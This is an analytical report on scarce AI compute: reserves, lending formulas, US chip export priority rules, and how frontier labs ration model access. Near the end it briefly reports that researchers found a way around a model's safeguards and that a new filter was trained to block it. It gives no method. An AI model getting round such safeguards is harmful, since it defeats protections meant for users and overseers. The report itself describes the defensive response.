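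At that rate of use, the small laboratory with a secret test of 200 tasks has none to spare and should already be writing new ones. If it let a partner expose 50 of the 200, the remaining 150 would have about a 2% chance of lasting nine months.

Even 205 may be too low. Evaluators use tests when laboratories release models, and releases can come in clusters. If a busy first month meant that all nine would be equally busy, the standard deviation would be 45 and the reorder point about 254. The nine-month lead time is also an estimate. If it has a standard deviation of two months, and use in one month is independent of use in the others, the reorder point is about 250.

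### When the forecast is wrong

A holder's records can understate its needs. McGill and van Ryzin describe this problem in airline data, where booking limits and full flights hide some of the demand. A laboratory that rations compute internally will have records of the GPUs its teams used, but perhaps not of those they asked for and didn't get, or never bothered to ask for. If it forecasts from those records, it will lend too much.

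Littlewood's rule also treats seats one at a time, while a training run may need thousands of connected chips at once. If the holder is slightly short, it may have to postpone the whole run. The value of one more chip then depends on whether it gives the holder enough for the run.

The original version of the rule also assumes that demand from the two groups of customers is independent. *Allocation of Airline Seats between Stochastically Dependent Demands* relaxes this assumption, a change that matters to compute lenders. When an ally suddenly asks for 2,000 GPUs to defend its networks, the holder may be about to face the same attack, so the request is a reason for the holder to raise its forecast of its own needs.

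The most serious difficulty is preparing for a crisis that has never happened before. In the 10,000-GPU example, suppose that in 2% of months the laboratory faces an emergency that requires 9,500 GPUs. To keep the total risk of a shortage at 5%, it must hold about 7,872 GPUs instead of 7,645. It therefore lends only 227 fewer and is still more than 1,600 short when the emergency comes. A percentile depends on how often shortages happen but not on how bad they are, so a rare disaster hardly changes it.

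If emergencies come in 6% of months, any reserve below 9,500 leaves more than a 5% risk, so the safe loan falls to 500. The laboratory could hardly tell from three years of records whether the true rate was 2% or 6%. The chance of seeing no emergency in 36 months is 48% at the lower rate and still 11% at the higher one.

Airlines have a partial remedy for rare events. McGill and van Ryzin note that past bookings give probabilities at or near zero for many unusual routes, so forecasters have to group those routes together. A government could similarly estimate how often any emergency calls for a lot of computing, without predicting each kind separately. But it would still have few cases, and it could learn little from past floods and epidemics about how many GPUs a dangerous new AI model would require.

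A major crisis can also change the other inputs to the calculation. When the United States increased its commitment in Vietnam, Kaplan wrote, the Army might have to re-estimate demand for almost everything in a depot. Reorder points rose, and stocks that had seemed plentiful were now below them. Industry could not always expand fast enough to keep to its normal delivery times. A safety margin based on peacetime variation would have been too small for many items at once.

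For rare emergencies, it makes more sense for officials to describe an emergency, work out how many chips and people the response would take and how soon, and hold that much. *Military inventory capacity and stock planning with surge and warning time*, by Calbert, Thiagarajan and Rahman, includes demand surges, warning time and supplier limits in its planning. Warning time is especially useful to a lender. A holder that can expect six weeks' warning can safely lend chips it can recall in four weeks, but with two days' warning the same loan would leave it short.

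### The pandemic consortium

In March 2020 the United States had to improvise an emergency lending scheme, the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which gave researchers free use of supercomputers and cloud services to study the virus. According to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a White House blueprint, the consortium grew to 43 members with a combined computing power of more than 600 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). The members came from government, universities, non-profit organisations and industry in "many nations". The council did not name the foreign members, so readers cannot use its account to compare what each country lent with what it received.

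Researchers submitted proposals, and the Consortium reviewed each one, matched the successful projects to suitable machines, and helped the researchers get started. It had a working procedure within a week because it borrowed the National Science Foundation's system for managing and reviewing proposals. By October 2021 it had reviewed more than 180 proposals, and more than 100 projects were running or finished. They included work on the structure of the virus, possible drugs and the delivery of medical supplies.

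The Consortium had no reserve of the kind described by the formulas above. Its members diverted machines from other research, which delayed projects in other fields and added to their staff's workload. The council worried that this might harm long-term competitiveness. Because the members had not signed formal agreements, they limited the scheme to open, publishable work. The council thought a simple way of handling confidential work would have made the scheme more useful, especially to companies developing treatments.

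The Consortium never seriously tested recall, because no owner had to take a machine back from a researcher mid-project to handle its own emergency. Participation was voluntary, and the Consortium wound down gradually as applications fell (Cohen and Patel, 2024, *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report*).

### A permanent reserve, so far on paper

The council's blueprint proposed a permanent version, the National Strategic Computing Reserve. A programme office would recruit providers and sign agreements with them before a crisis, write the rules for starting and stopping the reserve, and hold at least one exercise a year. A separate federal body would approve the rules for starting it and allocating its machines. Applicants would have to explain how ready they were, how much their work could help in the crisis, what resources they needed and how they would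 release their results.

The council suggested persuading federal computing centres to join by paying for extra capacity. It put the necessary amount at 20%, based on "experiences with similar models at agencies", but gave no data. McGill and van Ryzin say that no fixed percentage could work for every airline flight, because booking patterns vary so much. The same objection applies here, since an agency with steady demand may need less than 20% and a weather service in hurricane season may need more.

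The reserve is larger than the 20%. In ordinary times the centre would use the extra machines for its own work, which in effect compensates it for agreeing to hand over "a much larger fraction of the system" in an emergency. For example, a centre with 10,000 GPUs that receives 2,000 more and promises half its system would give up 6,000 GPUs in a crisis and keep 6,000, which is 40% fewer than it had before it joined.

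That payment would also be most of the cost. The council estimated $2 million a year each for the programme office and for software to connect the members' machines, plus 20% of an agency's spending on computing resources. An agency that spends $200 million a year on computing would therefore need another $40 million.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes supercomputers, told the council that a provider should not be able to opt out once its machines match an identified need. The firm also warned that a crisis could disrupt the machines in the reserve. These points are in tension because a provider affected by that crisis would have the strongest reason to opt out.

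Three years after the blueprint, Cohen and Patel described the reserve as "not yet an operational entity". Their report covers an August 2024 exercise in which 20 experts, mostly from government, discussed how a reserve might respond to a natural gas leak in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier. The participants had not settled how large a crisis should be to activate the reserve. They thought that agencies could solve the technical problems fairly quickly, but that getting legal authority to share resources could take months, even in a crisis.

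Legal delays count towards recall time in the loan formula. If an agency can clear its machines in a day but needs three months to get permission, its recall time is at least three months, and it should size its loans accordingly.

The reserve's pilot programme office brings together the Defense Department, the Army, the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation, the Energy Department's Office of Science and the federal computing research programme, NITRD. Its stated purpose is to "envision a pathway" to rapid access. The most recent activity on its page is a workshop in March 2025. The office appears to be still planning a reserve, so counting on it for chips would be a mistake.

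### OpenAI's letter and the comparison with oil

On 26 May 2026 OpenAI asked the leaders of both parties in Congress to address what it called a shortage of "strategic compute". Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, defined strategic compute as a dedicated, ready supply of the chips, data centres, energy infrastructure and technical operators needed to deploy the most advanced AI systems. He argued that models improve within months while new compute takes much longer to install, so the government must secure compute before it needs it. He cited news from four days earlier of the spy agencies' $9 billion request.

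OpenAI sells AI models to the government, and agencies with more suitable chips could buy more of its services. Lehane's letter also promotes Daybreak, the company's cyber-defence initiative, and its programme for giving advanced cyber models to verified defenders. These interests are a good reason to examine the proposal carefully, but the shortage is still credible because the newspaper based its account on current and former officials. Government purchases would also compete with OpenAI for scarce chips, so the proposal could hurt the company as well as help it.

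Lehane compared strategic compute to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of crude oil, but acknowledged "distinctions" without describing them. The comparison is sound in one respect, because oil and advanced chips are both hard to get quickly once a crisis has cut supplies or everyone wants them. A government that expects to need them therefore has to arrange access beforehand.

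But oil that the government stores this year will still be almost as useful as fuel in ten years, whereas idle GPU-hours are lost for good. Leaving 2,000 GPUs idle would waste about 17.5 million GPU-hours a year (2,000 × 8,760). Chips also age, so a five-year-old reserve might not be able to run the model needed in an emergency. Lehane implicitly accepted this when he asked for "refreshable" compute.

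A government can reuse the GPUs in a compute reserve for one emergency after another, but it has to replace each barrel it sells from an oil reserve. Oil is more like a held-out test in this respect, and a reorder point would suit oil better than the loan formula. Doubling an oil reserve lets a country cover the same shortfall for twice as long, while doubling a GPU reserve lets it do about twice as much work each day for as long as the chips remain useful.

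Lehane's main example was the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which ran OpenAI's o3 model for national security research. The laboratory could do this because it already had a suitable machine. That supports buying capacity early, but not keeping chips in reserve, because researchers were using Venado. The spy agencies lacked the chips to run current models for everyday work. An agency in that position needs more ordinary capacity before it can consider a reserve.

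The National Science and Technology Council compared its proposal to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which consists of commercial aircraft that carry paying passengers until the military needs them in a crisis. This comparison fits chips much better than oil does, because the owner keeps using the asset until the government needs it. The pilot office cites the Strategic National Stockpile of medical supplies, which is closer to chips than oil is in one respect, because its contents expire.

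### Idle chips, interruptible loans and surge rights

A holder can prepare for an emergency by keeping chips idle, by lending them to partners on condition that it can take them back at any time, or by paying a supplier for *surge rights*, which entitle it to extra capacity at short notice. In an example with invented prices, the holder wants to be sure of 2,000 GPUs. Owning and running them costs $2 per GPU-hour. Partners pay $1.20 per GPU-hour for chips lent on those terms. A supplier of surge rights charges $3.5 million a year, plus $4 for each GPU-hour used.

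| Arrangement | Cost in a year without an emergency | Cost in a year with a one-month emergency | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle reserve | $35.0 million | $35.0 million | Hours, if staff and software are ready |
| Preemptible reserve | $14.0 million | $15.8 million | Hours, plus time for the partner to save its work |
| Surge rights | $3.5 million | $9.3 million | Days or weeks, depending on the contract |

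An idle reserve is the fastest option and by far the most expensive. It may be only slightly faster than a preemptible reserve, because most users can save their work and leave within hours. An idle reserve makes sense mainly where outsiders cannot use the machines, as in some classified data centres. Even there, the agency could run its own less urgent work on the chips.

A preemptible reserve only works if the holder is willing to interrupt the partner. The holder may hesitate when the partner is an ally running important tests, or when ending the loan would reveal an emergency. Practice can make this easier. If the holder interrupts the partner for a day twice a year, both sides learn how long the handover takes, and the partner has a reason to save its work often.

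Preemption also allows a holder to lend much more than the loan formula suggests. Suppose the laboratory with 10,000 GPUs is using 5,000 today. It can lend 2,355 that it must give a month's notice to recall, and the other 2,645 if it can take them back immediately. A partner could run long training jobs on the first group and use the second for short jobs that it can rerun if they are interrupted.

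Surge rights are the cheapest option if emergencies are rare and short. At these prices, they become more expensive than a preemptible reserve once the holder uses them for more than about two and a half months a year. Speed is a greater concern than price, because the holder may have to move data and install software on unfamiliar machines, and for secret work it needs an accredited site.

The supplier could also fail to deliver. It can sell surge rights over the same chips to several customers, but it can't serve them all if they all claim the chips at once, as they might in a widespread cyberattack. A holder that relies on surge rights should find out how many other customers have rights to the same chips and who gets priority.

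## Rules that put domestic chip buyers first

When several customers want the same chips, the seller normally decides who gets them, but governments can override that decision. Since 2025, American legislators and officials have proposed or adopted several rules that put American buyers ahead of some foreign ones. Most of these rules set out what a chipmaker must prove to get an export licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which it needs before it can sell an advanced chip to a restricted country.

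| Rule | What triggers it | Who comes first | How the seller shows compliance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right of first refusal (GAIN AI Act) | A planned sale to a "country of concern" | Any American buyer who accepts the same terms | Public notice, a waiting period and a certificate | Passed the Senate in 2025 but reportedly dropped from the final defence bill |
| Supply certificate (BIS rule of January 2026) | A licence application to sell H200-class chips to China or Macau | American customers, for use in the United States | Certificate with data on orders, factory capacity and volume | Took effect 15 January 2026 |
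| Country quota (AI Diffusion Rule) | Total shipments to a country approach a ceiling | The United States and 18 close partners | BIS counts shipments against the ceiling | Never enforced; formally withdrawn November 2026 |
| Compulsory priority (Defense Production Act) | A government-backed order with a priority rating | The rated order, ahead of all ordinary customers | The supplier's order and delivery records | 2018 renewal ran to 30 September 2025; later extensions not researched |

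### The right of first refusal

In September 2025, Republican senator Jim Banks and Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren proposed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The text in the Congressional Record, *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), would require chipmakers to publish the price and quantity of chips before selling them to a buyer in an arms-embargoed country or a "country of concern". American buyers would then have at least 15 business days to request some or all of the chips on the same terms, and the seller would have to give them priority.

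The chipmaker would also have to certify that no American buyers were already waiting for that chip or a comparable one, that it did not expect the sale to create such a backlog or reduce production for American buyers, and that it was not offering foreign buyers better terms. BIS would have to refuse any application without this certification.

The backlog condition would probably have stopped more sales than the right of first refusal. Suppose a chipmaker offers 10,000 older chips to a Chinese company and no American asks for them. If even one American customer is still waiting for a "comparable" chip, the chipmaker can't sign the certificate and the sale fails. The amendment left BIS to decide how to measure a backlog. With supply as tight as it was in 2026, a strict measure would have made the bill a ban in practice.

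Press accounts disagreed about whether allies would also have to wait behind Americans. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* reported that Americans would come before customers in other countries, and its headline included allies. MacKenzie, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supported the bill, referred to sales "abroad" in *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision* and, a month later, to sales to "countries of concern" in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*.

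The confusion probably arose because the September amendment's licensing rule covered more countries than its rule giving Americans first refusal. The amendment required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere except to countries in three groups, known as A:4, A:5 and A:6. But it gave Americans first refusal only on chips bound for countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo and for countries of concern. It defined countries of concern as those that the Director of National Intelligence judged to be hosting, or intending to host, a military or intelligence facility linked to an embargoed country, such as a Chinese listening post. Exports to a partner outside the three groups would therefore have needed a licence, but Americans would not have had first refusal on the chips unless the partner was judged to be a country of concern.

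A companion proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), covered the same countries. The Senate passed its defence bill, which included the GAIN AI Act, on 9 October 2025. The definition of countries of concern had apparently changed by then, because Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* describes a group of about two dozen in the Senate version, including China, Hong Kong and Macau. The Senate version still did not cover sales to most allies.

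On 30 October John Moolenaar, a Republican congressman, published a narrower and more precise bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). It dropped the wide licence requirement and covered only companies that were located in a country of concern or had their headquarters or ultimate parent there. A request would count towards the backlog only if the buyer had documented its quantity, price and delivery date and the seller could not fill it within standard lead times. The chipmaker would have to look 12 months ahead, using what it knew, including what it had told investors. An American who claimed the chips would have to take real steps towards buying them within 15 business days.

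Moolenaar's bill would also have affected allies by letting "trusted United States persons" send chips to most other countries without the usual licence, as long as they kept ownership and control of the chips and installed no more than half of their total computing power abroad. An allied country might then have found it easier to attract an American-owned data centre than to buy its own chips.

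None of these versions gave allied buyers priority either. If a Japanese university and a Chinese company wanted the same chips and no American buyer did, the seller could choose the Chinese company.

The GAIN AI Act did not become law. The House's defence bill never contained it, and the White House opposed it. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reported in September that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, was urging Senate Republicans to drop it. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Nvidia then led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that got the act removed from the final defence package. Banks later said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists.

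Banks returned in 2026 with the AI OVERWATCH Act and got it into the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported in July. In early December Eastland wrote that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the final package, which still had to pass. The act aims to block sales of Blackwell-class chips, one generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, whether or not American buyers are waiting for chips.

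The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (June 2026), offered by the Republican congressman Brian Mast, covered similar ground but kept a supply test for the chips it did not ban. BIS would have to certify to Congress, at least 30 days before approving a licence, that the sale would not make the chips or major components such as high-bandwidth memory less available to Americans. Giving this job to BIS makes sense because a chipmaker can't see its competitors' orders. Congress had not released the final package when Eastland wrote, so it was unclear whether the certification requirement had survived.

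### The supply certificate

The rule that BIS adopted on 15 January 2026 governs sales to China, a rival, not lending to partners. It is still a useful model because it is an attempt to define when a seller has chips to spare.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case decisions on export licences for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, if they were already on sale in the United States. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse these licences. To qualify, a chip must have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and a *total processing performance* (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is an official score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations.

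Besides various security conditions, the applicant has to show that:

- the exports will not cause "any delay in fulfilling any existing or new orders" for any of its advanced chips from customers in the United States, for use there, allowing for normal lead times;
- production for China will not divert global foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for users in the United States;
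- the total TPP exported to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of the total TPP of the same product shipped to American customers, for use in the United States, since it went on sale there.

The volume test is the easiest to check, because BIS needs only shipping records. If American customers have received a million chips of one model, China can receive 500,000, or a third of the combined total. (The rule's introduction counts products and the rule itself counts TPP, but the result is the same for a single model.) But the test counts all shipments since the chip went on sale, so a chipmaker with large past sales in America could meet it even when no American can get the chip. The other two tests therefore have to prevent current shortages.

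The delay test covers all the applicant's advanced chips, so a delay to an American buyer waiting for a newer model counts too. The test is weak because it allows for normal lead times. Suppose the normal wait for a chip is eight months. An American buyer orders chips in January, the seller ships an identical batch to China in April, and the American buyer's chips arrive in September as promised. Under the test, the seller has caused no delay, although it could have supplied the American buyer five months earlier. A long shortage lengthens the normal wait, so the test becomes easier to pass when it should be strictest.

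The foundry test has no such loophole, but it requires the applicant to prove what would have happened otherwise, which is hard when foundries are full. In March 2026, Nvidia switched TSMC capacity from H200s for China to Vera Rubin chips. This showed that at least some of the capacity could make more advanced chips, which American customers would presumably have wanted. Nvidia could pass the test with chips already in a warehouse, because selling them takes up no factory time. For new production, it would have to show that the same capacity could not have served Americans, perhaps because a shortage of another component limited the supply of their chips. That seems difficult if Americans are already waiting for chips from the same production line.

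The most likely component is high-bandwidth memory, which the H200 needs and the foundry test does not cover. A chipmaker could pass the foundry test while using up memory that would have gone into chips for American buyers. Mast's certificate would close this gap.

BIS promises to check the certificates "using any methods it deems appropriate", but it does not seem to expect much paperwork. It estimated that the change would bring 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of work for applicants, or about 17 minutes per application. The estimate may be a formality, but an applicant could not document its own effect on the world's foundries in that time.

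BIS approved some sales, but according to Eastland, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by late 2026. The data behind the licences isn't public, so outsiders cannot tell how strictly BIS applied the tests.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued another rule, this time to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the controls by renting chips in other countries. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. That is more than 570 H200-class chips, at 21,000 TPP each.

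It is unclear whether the November rule changed the January supply tests. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists four main changes, none of which concerns those tests. But a summary could easily leave out a small amendment, so an exporter would need to check the regulation itself.

The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, all countries that might want to borrow or buy compute, but exempts qualifying recipients with American headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A qualifying American cloud company in Singapore can therefore take delivery while a Singaporean competitor waits for a licence. BIS justified the requirement by the risk that chips would end up in China, not by scarcity, but in a shortage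 the local company could still lose its place in the queue while it waits.

### The country quota

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy with few restrictions. Arms-embargoed countries such as China could expect to be refused. Most countries were in the middle tier, and each had a ceiling of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) for 2025 to 2027, roughly 50,000 H100 chips. Smaller orders did not count towards the ceiling, and approved data-centre companies could build beyond it.

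A quota is easier to run than a supply certificate, because BIS only has to keep a tally and chipmakers don't have to prove anything about American demand. But this quota was a way to control where computing power built up, and it would have protected American buyers only by accident because it took no account of how scarce chips were. Poland, a NATO ally in the middle tier, could have bought its full quota during a shortage while American universities waited. Once Poland reached its quota, BIS would have had to stop further sales even if there was a glut and no American buyer wanted the chips.

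Companies were due to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration withdrew it before then, calling it "ill-conceived", according to CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*. The withdrawal was a promise not to enforce the rule, which stayed in the regulations for another 18 months until the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS removed the country tiers and the programme for approved data centres. BIS also replaced the worldwide licence requirement with more targeted ones, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

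### Compulsory priority

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US government tell a supplier whose order to fill first. An authorised agency gives a contract a priority rating, either DO or, for a few programmes of the highest urgency, DX. A supplier that normally sells the item generally has to accept a rated order, and has to postpone ordinary orders if it can't otherwise deliver on time. DX orders take priority over DO orders.

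Suppose a server company will have 1,000 GPUs in June and has promised them all to American startups and universities. The Pentagon places a DO order for 300, so the company has to delay 300 of the promised GPUs. A DX order for 800 then arrives. The company fills that first and gives the remaining 200 to the DO order, leaving it 100 short. The startups and universities get nothing in June.

The company also has to pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so that they prioritize the parts it needs. But the Act does not bind foreign companies abroad, so an American chip designer could be legally required to prioritize an order while the factory in Taiwan that makes its chips is not. The Act can apply to TSMC's plants in Arizona, but they can't replace the ones in Taiwan.

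An allied government can benefit from a rating by asking an American agency to sponsor its order, because the Act defines national defence to include military and critical-infrastructure assistance to foreign nations. If the agency decides that the request serves American defence, the ally's order moves ahead of American companies' orders, which none of the export rules would allow.

It is hard to tell whether an agency has used a rating to buy AI chips, because the Pentagon routinely puts ratings on most of its contracts and could have bought AI servers this way without announcing it. The best-known use of the Act for AI was President Biden's 2023 order, which required developers to report information about their largest models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

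Congress also has to renew the priority power periodically. The 2018 renewal ran until 30 September 2025, so any rating issued after that date depends on a later extension. A government that plans to rely on American ratings in an emergency should therefore check whether the power is in force and which agency would sponsor its request.

### The argument over domestic priority

Banks and Warren's amendment justified putting Americans first by stating that demand for advanced chips far exceeded supply, and that Americans had to wait many months or longer while chipmakers sold to embargoed countries and countries close to them. It said those sales took up factory capacity that could have served Americans, including small businesses, startups and universities. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the bill a major win for economic competitiveness and national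 security, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025).

There is good evidence of a shortage, including the full production lines and rising rental prices described earlier, but much less evidence that exports to China were a major cause. The amendment gave no figures for how many chips went to embargoed countries or how many Americans were waiting for chips. Nvidia's switch to Vera Rubin shows that cutting off one market can free capacity for newer chips, but it doesn't show who received them.

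The GAIN AI Act would also have done little for startups and universities. It put American buyers ahead of those in countries of concern but did not rank American buyers against one another, and Moolenaar's version made clear that it gave officials no power to choose between them. A university could have asked for a small part of a shipment, but it would have had to pay the advertised price and move quickly, which a large cloud company could do much more easily. Legislators who want universities to have chips could reserve some for them or pay for the chips directly.

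Critics focused on what American chipmakers would lose abroad. Brookings argued that the act would undermine the global market for American chips and so weaken the AI leadership it was meant to protect. CSIS warned that the act would damage chipmakers' competitiveness and revive key features of the Diffusion Rule. Reason published its objection under the title *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (2025). According to Akin Gump, the White House feared that the act would hamper its strategy of flooding world markets with American technology and conflict with its recent chip deals with China.

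In the short run the lost revenue would probably be small. An American buyer who exercised first refusal would pay the same price as the foreign buyer, so the chipmaker would still make the sale. But it would lose revenue if the backlog condition blocked the export of chips that no American wanted. That loss could be large, since Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips sold to China and its region in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland.

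The larger claim is that, in the long run, Chinese customers who can't count on American chips may switch to Chinese ones and not come back. This forecast is plausible, but testing it would take data on how buyers behaved after earlier restrictions, and neither side has that data. Mast's amendment would have ordered the government to determine whether China would reduce its efforts to make its own chips if it could buy American ones, which suggests that the legislators behind it didn't already know the answer.

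Critics of chip controls also worry that allies will turn to other suppliers. This objection is reasonable for the Diffusion Rule, which capped purchases by dozens of friendly countries, but weak for the first-refusal part of the GAIN AI Act, which would not have restricted sales to most allies. CSIS's comparison of the two is fair insofar as both made exports depend on government permission, but the act would have restricted far fewer countries.

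The White House's later conduct weakens its objection in principle to a supply test. Less than four months after Sacks lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, BIS adopted a rule that also made sales to China depend on American customers not having to wait. The administration could apparently accept such a test as long as officials kept discretion over each case. Nvidia's position has shifted too. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called the act "detrimental" to the United States, but in December 2026 he told senators that the most advanced chips should go to American companies. When Banks reminded him of the earlier remark, he said he did not remember it.

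## Who gets a frontier laboratory's limited serving capacity

Most organisations that use a frontier model do not buy the chips it runs on, so how the laboratory ranks its users can matter more to them than any rule about chip sales.

### How a laboratory rations a model

The bluntest method is an *admission list*. The laboratory chooses which organisations may use the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April 2026. Others get no access, even at night when chips are idle. The list doesn't limit how much each member uses, so one heavy user can still slow down the others.

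A *rate limit* caps how much a user can send and receive in a given time, usually counted in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Every admitted user gets some capacity, but large jobs take longer. Britain's AI Security Institute had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra try to break into a simulated company network. The median run used 73.1 million tokens in 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At a limit of one million tokens an hour, that run would have taken at least 73 hours.

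With *reserved throughput*, the laboratory guarantees a customer a certain rate of requests and sets aside enough chips to handle them. Suppose the small laboratory's 400 serving GPUs can answer 1,000 requests a minute, and the laboratory reserves 300 requests a minute for a government agency. Everyone else shares the other 700, even when the agency sends only 50, unless the contract lets the laboratory lend out the agency's unused capacity.

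In a *priority queue*, all requests wait in line, but the laboratory answers higher-ranked ones first. This can be very hard on lower-ranked users when the service is busy. Take a single machine that handles one job at a time. Jobs arrive at random and vary in length, with an average of one minute. The agency's jobs need a fraction *a* of the machine's time, and its partners' jobs need a fraction *b*. If the agency goes first but can't interrupt a job that is already running, queueing theory gives these average waits in minutes:

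agency's wait = (a + b) / (1 − a)

partners' wait = (a + b) / [(1 − a) × (1 − a − b)]

The agency needs 30% of the machine's time. The partners need 60% at first, then 65% after a few more of them join.

| How busy the machine is | Who goes first | Agency's wait | Partners' wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Whoever came first | 9 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 90% | The agency | 1.3 minutes | 12.9 minutes |
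| 95% | Whoever came first | 19 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 95% | The agency | 1.4 minutes | 27.1 minutes |

A real service has many machines and much shorter waits, but the pattern is similar. When new partners join, the agency's wait barely changes because it has priority, while existing partners wait about twice as long.

Preemption goes further, because the agency doesn't have to wait for the current job to finish. A user who loses a short answer can ask again a few seconds later. But if the laboratory had interrupted the British test in its fifteenth hour, the institute could have lost nearly the whole run, unless its software had saved the work.

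Laboratories combine these methods and also ration by price. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it expected demand to be "very high, and difficult to predict" (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Customers who paid by usage got full access immediately. Subscribers, who pay a flat fee, would have the model for two weeks, then need to buy credits to use it until Anthropic had enough capacity to restore it to their plans. This ranking makes commercial sense because an extra request from a subscriber uses chip time but brings in no extra money.

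Anthropic changed the plan within six weeks. From 20 July it included Fable 5 in its Max and Team Premium subscriptions, at 50% of their usage limits, while Pro and Team Standard subscribers still had to use credits. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison attributes the change mainly to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If he is right, subscribers' access to Fable 5 depended on what a rival offered as well as on how many chips Anthropic had.

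### The Mythos dispute of April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 and gave access to about 50 companies and organisations that managed critical infrastructure. Later that month it proposed adding about 70 more, and the White House objected. The fullest account is *White House Opposes Anthropic's Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. Officials told Anthropic they were concerned about security. Some reportedly also worried that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve so many users without hampering the government's own use of the model.

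The compute worry is less well sourced than the security objection. The Journal attributed the security objection to several people familiar with the matter, but the compute worry to only one of them. An unnamed administration official confirmed to Bloomberg that the White House opposed the expansion (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026, *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access*). Bloomberg took the compute worry from the Journal and did not confirm it independently.

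Anthropic denied to Axios that compute was a constraint and said it was talking to the government about admitting more organisations. Neither side has published the figures needed to settle the dispute, such as how many chips Anthropic had for Mythos, how much of those chips' time the government used, and how much more 70 new users would have needed.

Anthropic showed some signs of being short of chips. It had recently made deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom for more computing power, but this would take time to come online. In June it cited capacity when it restricted subscribers' access to Fable 5. Anthropic's statement may still have been true, because a company can have enough chips to serve 120 organisations but not all its subscribers. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to make the statement, since customers may hesitate to rely on a supplier that admits to a shortage.

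Even if chips were scarce, the White House could have protected its own use with a priority rule instead of keeping other organisations out. The Journal pointed out that AI companies can give priority to users such as the government. In the queue example, the new partners raise the agency's wait from 9 minutes to 19 if everyone has equal rank, but only from 1.3 minutes to 1.4 if the agency goes first.

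A priority rule would not have answered the security objection, because every new organisation brings more accounts that someone could steal or misuse. Lowenkron and Anderson reported that a small group of unauthorised users gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release.

By early June, Anthropic had expanded Project Glasswing, its programme for trusted Mythos users, to roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude 'Fable 5' Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. That was far more than the 120 the White House had opposed, and it is unclear what changed. On 10 June, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that technology leaders at some government agencies were waiting for clear direction from the White House on how to get and use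 Mythos.

### The export order of June 2026

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because of a Commerce Department letter dated 12 June, which arrived three days after the models launched. The government cited security, but Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

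Anthropic said that several less capable models could find the same software flaws, but it also trained a new filter. The company said the filter blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless requests. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

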